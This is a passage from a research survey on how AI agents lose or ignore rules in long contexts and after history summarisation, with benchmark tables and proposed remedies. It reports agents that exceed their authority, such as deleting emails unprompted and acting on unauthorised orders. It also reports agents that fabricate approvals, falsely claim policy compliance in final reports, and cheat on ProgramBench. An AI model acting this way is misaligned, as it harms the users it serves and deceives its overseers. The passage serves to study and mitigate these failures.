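The comparison with the baseline also exaggerates the effect of length. After inserting the unrelated tasks, the researchers moved the browser to the final page of the last one, so the agent had to work out which website to return to, which it didn't have to do in the baseline. GPT-4.1 failed to get back to the right website in 72% of runs, and agents that failed at this usually carried on with the most recent unrelated task. All four models are from early 2025 or before, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents.

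### LOCA-bench: a bigger environment for the same task

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, February 2026) tested how agents cope when their data grows but their instructions stay the same. The researchers adapted 15 office tasks from an earlier benchmark and built local copies of services such as email, a calendar and an online shop. In one task, the agent has to find students' final exams in course announcements and emails, then enter them in a spreadsheet.

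A program fills these services from templates. The researchers can lengthen the exam task by adding courses, exams and distracting messages. They measure each environment's size by using scripted tool calls to fetch everything the agent needs to read, then counting the tokens in the results. Each task has five random versions at each of seven sizes from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, for 525 samples in all. A script compares the final state of the services with the correct one, and any error makes the run a failure.

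The table shows the percentage of tasks completed at each environment size.

| Model | Window | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 96K | 128K | 256K |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 45.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 400K | 72.0 | 70.7 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0 | 57.3 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
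| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7 | 80.0 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 16.0 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 200K | 69.3 | 62.7 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 22.7 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 200K | 76.0 | 69.3 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 14.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260K | 74.7 | 56.0 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 13.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

Context overflow affected some of these scores. At the largest size, Claude Opus 4.5's runs averaged 1.84 million tokens, nine times its context window. The harness kept only the most recent tokens, so the agent had to fetch lost information again. The paper's average for this model, 68.1%, excludes the largest size. Including it lowers the average to 60.5%.

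GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash are better examples of performance declining before the context window is full. At the largest size, their runs averaged about 158,000 and 142,000 tokens, or 40% and 13% of their windows, yet both had lost more than two thirds of their original success rate.

Some of the decline may come from extra work rather than irrelevant text, because a larger environment can also contain more to do. LOCA-bench keeps the instructions fixed, but an agent with more exams to enter has more chances to make an error, so its success rate would fall even if the longer context did no harm. GPT-5.2 also made twice as many tool calls at 128K as at 8K, and Mittal's experiments suggest that the number of steps matters more than the length of the context.

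Many agents also stopped reading too early. In the largest environments, GPT-5.2 retrieved an average of 125,000 tokens through its tools, about half of what the scripted calls collected. In one run, an agent fetched the first 100 products in a shop, found none that matched, and concluded that it had checked the whole catalogue, which held more than 200.

Zeng and colleagues describe three other failures that they rarely saw in short contexts. Agents combined sources poorly, for example by using exam dates from announcements and ignoring those in emails. Agents also changed facts they had already found. One retrieved a vibration reading of 1.61 and later wrote it into its code as 2.46. Finally, agents missed explicit instructions about format.

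In the example of a missed format instruction, the agent had to calculate conversion rates for website tests and record them in an existing file without changing its column names. The expected names were "A_conversion %" and "B_conversion %", but the agent wrote "A_conversion_pct" and "B_conversion_pct". The run failed even though the rates shown in the example were correct. An accounting program that requires the original column names would also reject such a file.

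The paper attributes this failure to the agent never inspecting the file, but its trace shows the agent calling a tool to read it. Either that call worked and the agent failed to use the correct names already in its context, or the call didn't work and the agent failed to read the file. The paper gives only one example of each type of failure and no counts, so it can't show how quickly format failures increase with length.

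All these models predate the current generation. LLM Stats' *LOCA-Bench (256k)*, a leaderboard for the largest size, lists MiniMax M3 at 49.3%. That is more than twice the best score in February and nine times MiniMax-M2.1's score.

### HANDBOOK.md: long policies in ordinary office work

The refund agent also has to obey a long procedure while it works, which LOCA-bench hardly tests. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) contains 65 tasks built around company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, or about 8,000 to 79,000 tokens. The tasks cover finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing. Each task has its own version of a handbook, with different thresholds or approval rules, so an agent can't rely on a version it has seen before.

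The request itself is usually short, for example to deal with the day's emails according to the handbook. A program then checks 3 to 27 criteria per task, 824 in total. About 28% of the criteria require the agent to avoid a forbidden action. A run passes only if it meets every criterion.

In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting passed 36.2% of runs, the best result among 30 configurations. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 23.5%, Claude Opus 4.8 21.9%, Kimi K3 11.9% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 11.2%. A month earlier, the best score was 21.9%. These results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

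Strict grading, which requires a run to meet every criterion, understates how well the agents do most of the work. With 12.7 criteria per task on average, an agent that met each one independently 92% of the time would pass only about 35% of runs. When the researchers allowed one missed criterion, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate rose from 21.9% to about 46%. But the missed criterion was often an approval or a limit on what the agent could do, the sort of rule a company most needs its agents to follow.

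Panavas and colleagues read failed runs and found four common patterns, although they don't report how often each occurred:

- **A request overrides the policy.** A handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal. A vice-president who was not one of them ordered one by email, and GPT-5.5 carried it out in every run the researchers examined. In one run, it searched for the required authorisation, found none and went ahead anyway.
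- **The agent ignores the result of its own check.** Claude Opus 4.8 looked up who had approved a $7,500 item. It was the junior analyst who had incurred the expense, but the model confused the analyst with the financial controller and cleared the item.
- **The agent skips a check and assumes it passed.** It then acts as if it had the result.
- **The final report claims compliance anyway.** Nearly every failed run ended this way, often with references to the very sections that the agent had broken.

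One medical billing case shows the last two patterns together. The handbook required laboratory results from the past six months before the agent could ask an insurer to approve a drug. If the results were older, the agent had to put the case on hold. The laboratory report was dated 29 September 2025, as its file name showed, and the task took place on 30 March 2026, so the report was one day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request without opening the report, then wrote that it had processed the case "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure".

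A larger context window wouldn't have prevented this failure. Runs averaged about 17 steps, and the harness never compacted a history, so the rule can't have been lost in a summary. The laboratory report was also available, but the agent never loaded it into the context.

Panavas and colleagues conclude that a policy's influence fades with distance and competing signals. Their examples fit this conclusion, but they varied neither factor. To test the effect of length, they would have to run the same tasks with only the relevant pages of the handbook. They could test the effect of competing requests by removing the vice-president's email and giving the same order through an authorised person.

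### Proposed causes

One proposed cause is that attention spreads over more text. When a language model produces a token, each of its attention heads gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose one token is relevant and its score is higher than that of each of the others by g. With n tokens in total, its weight is:

weight = e^g / (e^g + n − 1)

If g = 8, the relevant token gets 75% of the weight among 1,000 tokens but 3% among 100,000. This is only an illustration, because real models have many attention heads and can learn to separate relevant tokens more sharply. Eliav's models had almost perfect recall at 64,000 tokens, which shows that they can often find one fact in a long text.

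The direct evidence about attention comes from small transformers. In a study that Kutomanov describes, Gong and Zhang trained them on a memory task and found that their attention became more dispersed as they had to look further back. Song and colleagues also blame attention for their agents' mistakes, but in their retests they measured only whether the answers were right.

Similar items in the context may reduce accuracy more than length does. Kutomanov also describes an experiment by Wang and Sun in which models read a series of updates to named values and had to report the latest value of each. With the length held fixed, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two names to below 5% with 46. This experiment separates the effect of similar items from the effect of length better than any of the agent studies. The refund agent may therefore have more trouble with 40 similar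 order records than with one long, unrelated document.

A third explanation is that models copy patterns from recent history. This could explain the loops in the web-agent study and why some agents continued the last unrelated task. But the researchers had left the browser on that task's page, so the agents may have been responding to the page rather than their history. A better test would keep the page and the context length the same and change only the content of the recent history.

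Instructions can also conflict, as they did when the vice-president ordered the dismissal. Compatible instructions seem to interfere with each other less. Vasileva, in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 14 models up to 12 constraints on a text and found that failures on different constraints were almost independent (an average correlation of 0.017). If following one constraint had often meant breaking another, the correlations would have been clearly negative. Vasileva concludes that the failures are mostly additive. However, adding constraints hurt performance on constraints about how parts of the text relate to each other 2.4 times as much as on those about individual words, regardless of how hard they were alone, which suggests that the models also have some general limit on how much they can handle.

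The order in which models process text may explain why they favour instructions near the beginning. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) compares two models trained to recall lists. The one that processed the list strictly in order recalled the first items almost perfectly, while the one that could read in both directions did not favour them. The study attributes the advantage of recent items to how often the training data requires recent information. These results come from simple lists, and it is unclear how much of an agent's behaviour they explain.

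## Experiments on which rules survive when history is summarised

In the experiments above, the rules stayed in the context even when the models failed to apply them. Summarising the history, or compaction, can remove a rule from the context. To measure how often this happens, researchers plant a rule in a history, have a model summarise the history and check whether the summary contains the rule. They can then test whether the agent breaks the rule, which the records of real coding sessions left unclear.

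### The inbox experiment

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the OpenClaw incident with gpt-oss-120b. They gave the agent an inbox of 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens), asked it to suggest deletions, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". This instruction was the only safeguard, because the delete tool needed no confirmation. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the same model summarised it using OpenClaw's summarisation prompt. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or one of four similar phrases, none of which authorised any deletion.

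The team produced 20 histories this way and continued each one with all five phrases, for 100 sessions.

| Stage | Sessions with a deletion |
| --- | ---: |
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction restated | 13 of 100 |

The agent deleted emails in 37% of the sessions where the summary left out the instruction (28 of 75) and in 8% of those where the summary kept it (2 of 25). This makes Yue's explanation of her own case much more plausible.

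The sessions are not independent, because each group of five shares one history and one summary. The 25 sessions where the instruction survived come from only five summaries. The zero rate before compaction comes from 20 runs, so the true rate could still be as high as about 15%.

Restating the instruction more than halved the number of sessions with deletions, but 13 sessions still had them. In one, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. Even a perfect summary would probably not have prevented all 30 failures.

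### Planting rules in long histories

For a broader test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 rules, such as "show me what you're about to do" before sending a message, search the web before answering, and use metric units. They inserted them into three kinds of history, each about 100,000 tokens long:

- **Chat:** about 128 real conversations with ChatGPT on related topics, joined together.
- **Tool use:** about seven agent runs, joined together.
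- **Research:** a single long run in which an agent searches the web to answer one question.

The team ran 750 tests per kind of history for most summarisers, combining each of 50 histories with each of 15 rules. By default, the team added the rule to the first user message and introduced it with "For the rest of this session".

The experiments measured two outcomes, retention and compliance. Retention is the share of summaries that still contain the rule as an instruction, even if reworded. GPT-5.4 judged this, and a human who labelled 50 of the summaries without seeing its verdicts agreed on all of them. Compliance is the share of cases in which a model that has read the context follows the rule. The tests usually added a request and asked the model to choose between two responses, only one of which obeyed the rule.

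The table shows retention. The last two rows use histories of 220,000 tokens and 300 tests per kind.

| Method | Prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Keep the last five turns | – | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2 (deletes individual tokens) | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Anthropic | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Anthropic | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
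| gpt-oss-120b | Anthropic | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenClaw | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Anthropic | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenClaw | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The average of these 24 figures is 17%, which is the study's headline result. The figures range from 0% to 98%, and a quarter of them come from methods that don't write a summary, so the average doesn't represent any particular system. GPT-5.4-mini averages 50% and the open models average 9%. The OpenClaw prompt has a section for constraints and preferences, which may explain its better results on tool use and research, but it did worse than Anthropic's prompt on chats.

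The compliance results show how much of the harm comes from the summary. For six of the rules, the team also let the model respond freely and call tools. These are the results for tool-use histories that gpt-oss-120b summarised with Anthropic's prompt:

| What the model saw | Compliance, two options | Compliance, free response |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Full history without the rule | 43.3% | 27.8% |
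| Full history with the rule | 66.0% | 73.4% |
| Summary of the history with the rule | 49.3% | 31.8% |
| Summary, then the rule restated | 97.0% | 99.7% |

Some compliance happens by chance or habit, so the team also calculated effective retention:

effective retention = (compliance with summary − compliance without rule) / (compliance with rule restated − compliance without rule)

For free responses, this is (31.8 − 27.8) / (99.7 − 27.8), or about 6%, so the summary removed nearly all of the rule's effect. The same calculation for the full history gives 63%, so more than a third of the possible effect was already missing before any compaction. This fits the earlier evidence that models follow distant instructions less reliably.

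### Length, position and wording

Retention was about 90% for tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew. The position of the rule also mattered. For gpt-oss-120b with the OpenClaw prompt, retention was as follows:

| Position of the rule | 50,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| First user message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle user message | 70% | 57% |
| Last user message | 81% | 80% |

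Wang and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the rule and the request for a summary, which comes at the end. The results fit this explanation well, since doubling the length moves the first message much further from the request but leaves the last message next to it, and only the last message's retention stayed the same. A shortage of space in the summary is a less likely cause, because the summaries were about 600 tokens long in both cases and a shortage should have affected rules in the last message too.

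Rules survived somewhat more often when their wording marked them as lasting or important. With Anthropic's prompt, gpt-oss-120b retained 9% of plainly worded rules in tool-use histories. Adding "For the rest of this session" raised this to 19%, adding "This is an important constraint:" raised it to 22%, and using both raised it to 24%. Repeating a rule in the chats also helped, mostly over the first ten repetitions and little after about 30.

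Averaged over the three kinds of history, every summariser did worst on rules about how to work, such as searching before answering. Real coding sessions showed a similar weakness. Summaries can also weaken an agent's adherence to output rules. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compared an agent's last decision when it had the full history with its last decision when it had a summary instead, and found that the summary made it less likely to use the required output format. A refund agent could therefore start producing faulty records after its history is summarised, even if all its earlier records were valid.

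### From a missing rule to a broken one

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tests more directly whether agents break the rules that summaries omit. Each of its nine scenarios starts with a policy, continues with harmless tasks and ends with a request that would break the policy. The policies include a ban on emailing people outside the company and a $100 spending limit. A program checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden action, so no language model is needed to judge whether the agent broke the policy.

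Seven models attempted each scenario three times under seven conditions, for 1,323 episodes. The main results, with 27 episodes per model in each condition, were:

| Model | No policy | Policy in full history | Policy, then compaction |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
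| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Compaction raised violations from 0% to 30% overall. The first column shows how often the models took the forbidden action with no policy against it. Losing a policy mostly returns an agent to this usual behaviour. Chen notes that DeepSeek-V4-Flash took the forbidden action more often after compaction than without any policy (16 episodes against 10), but the difference could easily be chance.

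For five of the models, a language-model judge also checked whether the policy survived in the summary. The models violated the policy in none of the 90 episodes where it survived and in 38% of the 315 where it did not. Text from outside the conversation can also cause a summary to omit a rule, and two thirds of these episodes included such text. When three judges voted on 81 episodes, the results were almost the same, with violations in none of the 18 episodes where the policy survived and in 40% of the 63 where it did not. One of the three judges labelled every policy as missing, so its votes were useless.

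A further test with GLM-5.1 gives stronger evidence that the missing policy was the cause. The model never broke the policy when given an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. When a summary omitted the policy, the model broke it in 60% of runs, and when the policy was restored to the same summary, violations fell to zero. This rules out length as the cause at 5,900 tokens, but not in histories of 100,000 tokens.

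The 30% also depends on how short the summaries are, and Chen deliberately used a tight word limit. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of policies that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and the share of runs in which agents broke them rose from 7% to 28%. Few operators would accept a 15-word summary of a long session, but agents also often broke the policy with an existing summariser, from the open-source memory library LangMem. In 20 runs each, DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke it 95% of the time and GLM-5.1 70%.

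### The summariser and the agent

GLM-5.1 had no violations after compaction in the main test, either because it wrote good summaries or because it behaved cautiously even without the policy. To separate these explanations, Chen had three models summarise the histories, then ran all three as agents on each model's summaries. This test used only the five company-specific policies, and the table shows violations over 15 runs for each combination of summariser and agent.

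| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent | Average |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% | 60% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% | 9% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% | 53% |
| Average | 55% | 38% | 29% | |

GLM's summaries kept violations low for every agent that used them. GLM itself broke the policy in more than half of runs when it worked from another model's summary. Its good result in the main test therefore came mostly from its summaries.

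Violations depend on both the summariser and the agent, although Chen attributes them to the summariser alone. Changing the summariser moves the average rate by 51 percentage points, and changing the agent moves it by 26. With DeepSeek's summaries, the rate was 93% with one agent and 33% with another. Each combination had only 15 runs, so the smaller differences are unreliable, but the advantage of GLM's summaries is too large to be chance. An operator who uses a cheaper model to write summaries should therefore test those summaries for missing rules, even if the main agent is very reliable.

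### Where the rule is and what it forbids

In another test with three models, Chen delivered the same policies in different ways. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the policy was in a user message, 45 points when it was in the agent's stored memory and 33 points when it came from a tool. The rate did not increase when the policy was in the system message.

The last result was almost guaranteed by the setup, because the harness kept the system message whole and summarised the rest. It is still useful to operators, who can often choose where to put a rule, but they need to know exactly what their harness keeps. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code reloads the system prompt and the project's main instruction file after a compaction. It summarises rules from instruction files in subfolders along with the conversation, and reloads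 them only when the agent next works on a matching file.

Violations also rose much more for company-specific policies than for general safety rules that models learn in training. Compaction raised violations of the five company policies by an average of 50 percentage points, with rises of 62 points for the ban on outside emails and 43 for the spending limit. It raised violations of the four safety rules by an average of 6 points. Violations of the ban on destroying production data rose by 14 points, and violations of the ban on disclosing a customer's social security number did not rise.

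Models often refuse obviously dangerous requests without being told to, so their behaviour may not change when a summary drops a safety rule. The result therefore doesn't show that summaries preserve safety rules better. The refund agent's $200 limit is a local policy that a model would not learn in training. A safety test that covers only obviously dangerous actions could miss the loss of a rule like this.

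### Repeated summaries

A long run may need many compactions. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each one works on the output of the last and can only discard more information.

Salle and colleagues measured which rules survive summarisation on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The first message contains three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The harness didn't repeat this message after the history was summarised, so the rules remained only if the summary restated them. The summarisation prompt included a request for constraints that should persist.

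On average, 0.9 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.9 after the tenth and 2.7 after the thirtieth. The models differed widely:

| Model | Rules missing per summary, of 3 | Summaries missing all 3 |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

A human who checked 110 summaries blind mostly agreed with the judge. When they disagreed, the judge had usually counted a rule as present that the human thought was missing, so the true losses may be slightly higher.

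The increase over a run is harder to interpret because some models compact their history far more often than others. At the lowest compaction threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 28 compactions per run across the study's benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged five. The averages for later compactions therefore probably come mostly from models that lose more rules at every stage, and so exaggerate how quickly any one model loses rules.

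*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) avoids this problem by following the same 20 real instruction files through five rounds of compaction. Using Claude Code's compaction prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 53% of the safety rules after one round and 10% after five. Each round halved the text, so about 3% of the original length remained after five rounds. A less severe limit would presumably have preserved more rules.

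An agent can recover information it lost, but may lose it again. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), an agent read ten facts once and then went through 108 compactions. Partway through, a search happened to bring all ten facts back into the context. The next two summaries included them, but the third did not, and the final summary contained none. A harness that re-inserts a rule therefore has to do so after every compaction.

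### Rule loss and cheating on ProgramBench

Some agents on ProgramBench cheated, for example by downloading the original source code. Salle and colleagues state in their main text that cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules could not have started it. Their detailed counts support this for only one of the three models:

| Model | Runs with a violation | Before the first compaction | After a summary that dropped the rule | After a summary that kept the rule | Unclear |
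| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The figures for the GPT models do not show that losing rules causes cheating. These models' summaries omitted most of the rules at almost every compaction, so most later violations would come after a rule was omitted even if the omission had no effect.

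For a fairer comparison, the team looked only at runs with no violation before the first compaction and counted how often agents broke each rule between one compaction and the next. Agents broke rules missing from the summary in 0.6% of cases (23 of 3,940) and rules that survived in 0.3% (3 of 1,040), a difference that could easily be due to chance. All 26 violations were of the ban on internet access.

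Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, also found that a missing policy doesn't necessarily lead to a violation. In a test of behaviour, agents took no unsafe actions in 90 attempts, even though related tests showed that harnesses often lose policies stored in the task history.

These results are compatible with Chen's. Chen's scenarios end with a request to do what the policy forbids, and the models complied with that request about half the time when there was no policy. On ProgramBench, an agent has many ways to proceed without breaking a rule. The harm from losing a rule depends on how often the agent would take the forbidden action without it, so a violation rate from one task can't be applied to another.

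Agents can break a rule even when it is still in their context. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 103 scenarios, without summarising the history, in which a user sets a task with a safety rule, discusses other things for about 6,000 tokens and then returns to the task. GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 12.4% of runs when the rule appeared only in the earlier history, and in 1.0% when the user restated it.

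Chen's agents, by contrast, never broke a policy that was still in a full history, possibly because Chen's policies were general rules for the agent, while the other study's rules were specific to a task. An agent could more easily treat a task's rule as expired by the time the user returned to that task.

### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

Wang and colleagues found average retention of 17%, while Salle and colleagues found 81% in real coding sessions. These results may not conflict, because the studies differ in at least five ways, most of which favour higher retention in the coding sessions.

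The 17% comes mostly from open models and methods that don't write summaries. On ProgramBench, with the same rules and prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 83% of the rules and GPT-5.3-Codex only 9%. The choice of model alone can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between the studies.

Changing the prompt raised GPT-5.4-mini's retention on research histories from 26% to 98%. The coding sessions used Claude Code's own prompt, so neither figure applies to them.

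Many constraints in the coding sessions described the product, and the summaries rarely left those out. The planted rules had little to do with the surrounding text. In the chats, the rule came from the first of about 128 joined conversations, so a summariser might reasonably have treated it as no longer in force.

The 17% figure applies to rules in the first user message, which is usually the worst place for them. In the coding sessions, constraints could come from any point before the compaction.

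People and agents repeat rules as they work. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints from real software issues, using the histories of agents that had worked on those issues. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5% of these constraints but almost none of the planted rules. Some agents had restated the constraint late in the run, so it was still in the turns that were kept.

No study varies all five factors, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Natural rules alone probably can't explain the gap, because the best summariser in that last test kept only 28.6%. The most informative experiment would be to run Wang and colleagues' summarisers on the coding sessions. Until someone does this, an operator can learn more from summarising a few dozen of its own sessions than from either average.

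### Keeping rules out of the summary

Asking the summariser to preserve rules is the easiest remedy, but it is not very reliable. When Wang and colleagues added an explicit request to Anthropic's prompt and tested it on the chats, retention rose from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Storing the rules separately worked much better. In the same study, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and decides whether it contains an instruction that should apply for the rest of the session. If so, the model adds a one-sentence version of the instruction to a list. It also reads the previous assistant message, to interpret phrases such as "do that going forward", and the existing list, to avoid duplicates. After each compaction, the harness adds the list to the end of the summary.

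| Histories | Rules in summary | Rules in list | Compliance with summary | Compliance with list added |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

Reading all the user messages in a 100,000-token history took at most 13 seconds. The test was fairly easy, though, because the planted rules began with "For the rest of this session", which is exactly what the small model was checking for. Yue's instruction had no such phrase. The method also reads only user messages, so the refund agent would miss a new limit in a document or a tool result. The team describes how to add rules to the list but not how to remove them, so a manager's later permission might leave two conflicting instructions in the context.

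Chen tested a similar remedy called constraint pinning. The harness stores the rule word for word, re-inserts it after every compaction and checks that it is still there. Violations fell to 0% for all seven models, and pinning added about 47 tokens per compaction. The agents completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the policy was in the full history, so pinning didn't make them too cautious.

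Pinning requires a quotable rule, so it doesn't cover unstated expectations. It also can't establish who may change a rule. When a later message falsely claimed the operator's authority, agents broke the pinned rule in up to 17% of runs. Chen concludes that genuine changes need a separate channel that text in the conversation can't imitate. The inbox experiment suggests another limit, since some agents deleted emails even after the user restated the instruction.

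Harnesses can also fail to recognise a rule. Zerhoudi and colleagues classify each line of an agent's instructions and leave those identified as rules unchanged. Over five rounds, this preserved 96% of the rules that the classifier had found. In a separate test, GPT-5.4-mini recognised every rule phrased as a command but only 62% of those phrased as facts, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". Asking whether removing a line could make some action unsafe raised this to 90%. If the rules don't fit in the space available, the system reports the result as unsafe, and the operator has to allow more space or divide up the material.

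Shen and colleagues combined stored rules with a program that checks each proposed action before it runs. They tested the parts separately and together on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, and counted cases where it completed a task safely when reminded of the rule but unsafely when not. Restoring the relevant rules reduced these cases from 27.8% to 3.7%, and checking the actions reduced them to 1.7%. Using both reduced them to 1.9%, slightly more than with checking alone, but the agent completed more tasks safely than with either part by itself. The refund shop could apply the same idea by having its refund tool reject any payment above $200 without a recorded approval. The limit would then hold even if the summary omitted the rule or the agent ignored it.

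## Experiments on producing output that fits a schema

An agent can keep every rule in its context and still fail at the last step, writing a record that another program will accept. Experiments show that software can prevent most format failures when the schema is small. Large schemas are much harder, and format checks cannot establish whether the values are right.

### Types of format failure

The refund agent's record has three required fields. A valid one looks like this:

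`{"order": "A1043", "amount": 40, "decision": "approve"}`

| Failure | Example | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invalid syntax | `{"order": "A1043", "amount": 40, "decision": "approve",}` | JSON does not allow a comma before the closing bracket |
| Text around the JSON | `Here is the record: {"order": "A1043", "amount": 40, "decision": "approve"}` | The parser expects a bracket and finds a sentence |
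| Truncation | `{"order": "A1043", "amount": 40, "deci` | The output ends too early |
| Missing required field | `{"amount": 40, "decision": "approve"}` | There is no order number |
| Wrong type | `{"order": "A1043", "amount": "40", "decision": "approve"}` | The amount is text, not a number |
| Broken limit | `{"order": "A1043", "amount": 40, "decision": "partly approve"}` | The schema does not allow this decision |

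Models also often put the JSON inside a code fence, a pair of lines of three backticks each that chat applications use to display code. A strict parser rejects this just as it rejects an introductory sentence.

Small models sometimes return the schema itself instead of a record. *VAREX* (2026), a test of data extraction from documents, found that some models with fewer than 4 billion parameters copied parts of the schema into 2–3% of their outputs when the schema was flat. The rate rose to 68–69% when the schema contained reusable definitions. A model given a template with empty values never made this mistake.

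### Why large schemas are harder

The r^H model applies to fields as well as steps. A model that gets each field right with probability 0.99 gets all three fields of the refund record right 97% of the time, but all 369 fields of a large schema only about 2% of the time (0.99^369). At 0.999 per field, it gets the large schema entirely right 69% of the time, and it would need about 0.9997 per field to do so 90% of the time.

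In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) tested a schema of this size. They gave six models 35 PDF documents and asked for the contents as JSON, using five schemas. People had extracted the 12,867 correct values by hand. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Documents | Fields in schema | Nesting depth | Average pages | Average output tokens | Valid outputs |
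| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Sports results | 12 | 6 | 3 | 3,416 | 27 of 30 |
| Credit agreements | 13 | 3 | 137 | 883 | 40 of 60 |
| Research papers | 16 | 5 | 42 | 25,366 | 14 of 36 |
| Résumés | 31 | 4 | 3 | 3,222 | 26 of 42 |
| Company financial reports | 369 | 4 | 60 | 24,418 | 0 of 42 |

No model produced valid output for any of the financial reports. Long documents were not the main obstacle. All 20 failures on credit agreements happened because Anthropic's API rejected PDFs of more than 100 pages, and the other four models produced valid output every time. The sports results had the deepest schema and the highest validity, so deep nesting did not prevent valid output either.

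Ferguson and colleagues conclude that the number of fields and the length of the output predict failure best. The results fit this, but five schemas are too few to separate the two causes properly. The most useful comparison is between the research papers and the financial reports, which both needed about 25,000 tokens of output. For the research papers, whose schema had 16 fields, 39% of the outputs were valid, but none were valid for the financial reports, whose schema had 369. Output length alone therefore can't explain the complete failure on financial reports.

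The 0% also depends on a strict parser. Of the 42 failed outputs for financial reports, 20 had a trailing comma like the one in the first example above, and 19 were empty. A more tolerant parser might have accepted some of the outputs with trailing commas, if they had no other faults. The models also ran with default API settings, and changing those settings might prevent some of the empty responses.

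Ferguson and colleagues report that 72.9% of the fields in valid outputs were correct. Their counts for each type of document imply about 45% (844 of 1,874), so they must have used a different denominator. Either way, the models made many errors even on the schemas they could handle.

Some later systems do better with large schemas. A different benchmark of the same name, *ExtractBench* (July 2026), tested this. On its large schemas, the best system scored about 90 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both missing and wrong values. Seven systems scored below 50, largely because they rejected the schema and returned nothing. Gemini returned no output even for a tax form with 152 fields.

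### Valid records with wrong values

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured format and content separately. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the answer with the correct one. The texts were 5,000 sets of encyclopaedia passages, 209 documents converted from images and 115 meeting transcripts.

On the encyclopaedia passages, the median model satisfied the schema 97.5% of the time. The most accurate model, GLM-4.7, got 83.0% of the values right. GPT-5.4 satisfied the schema in 99.97% of cases but got every value right in only 48.6%.

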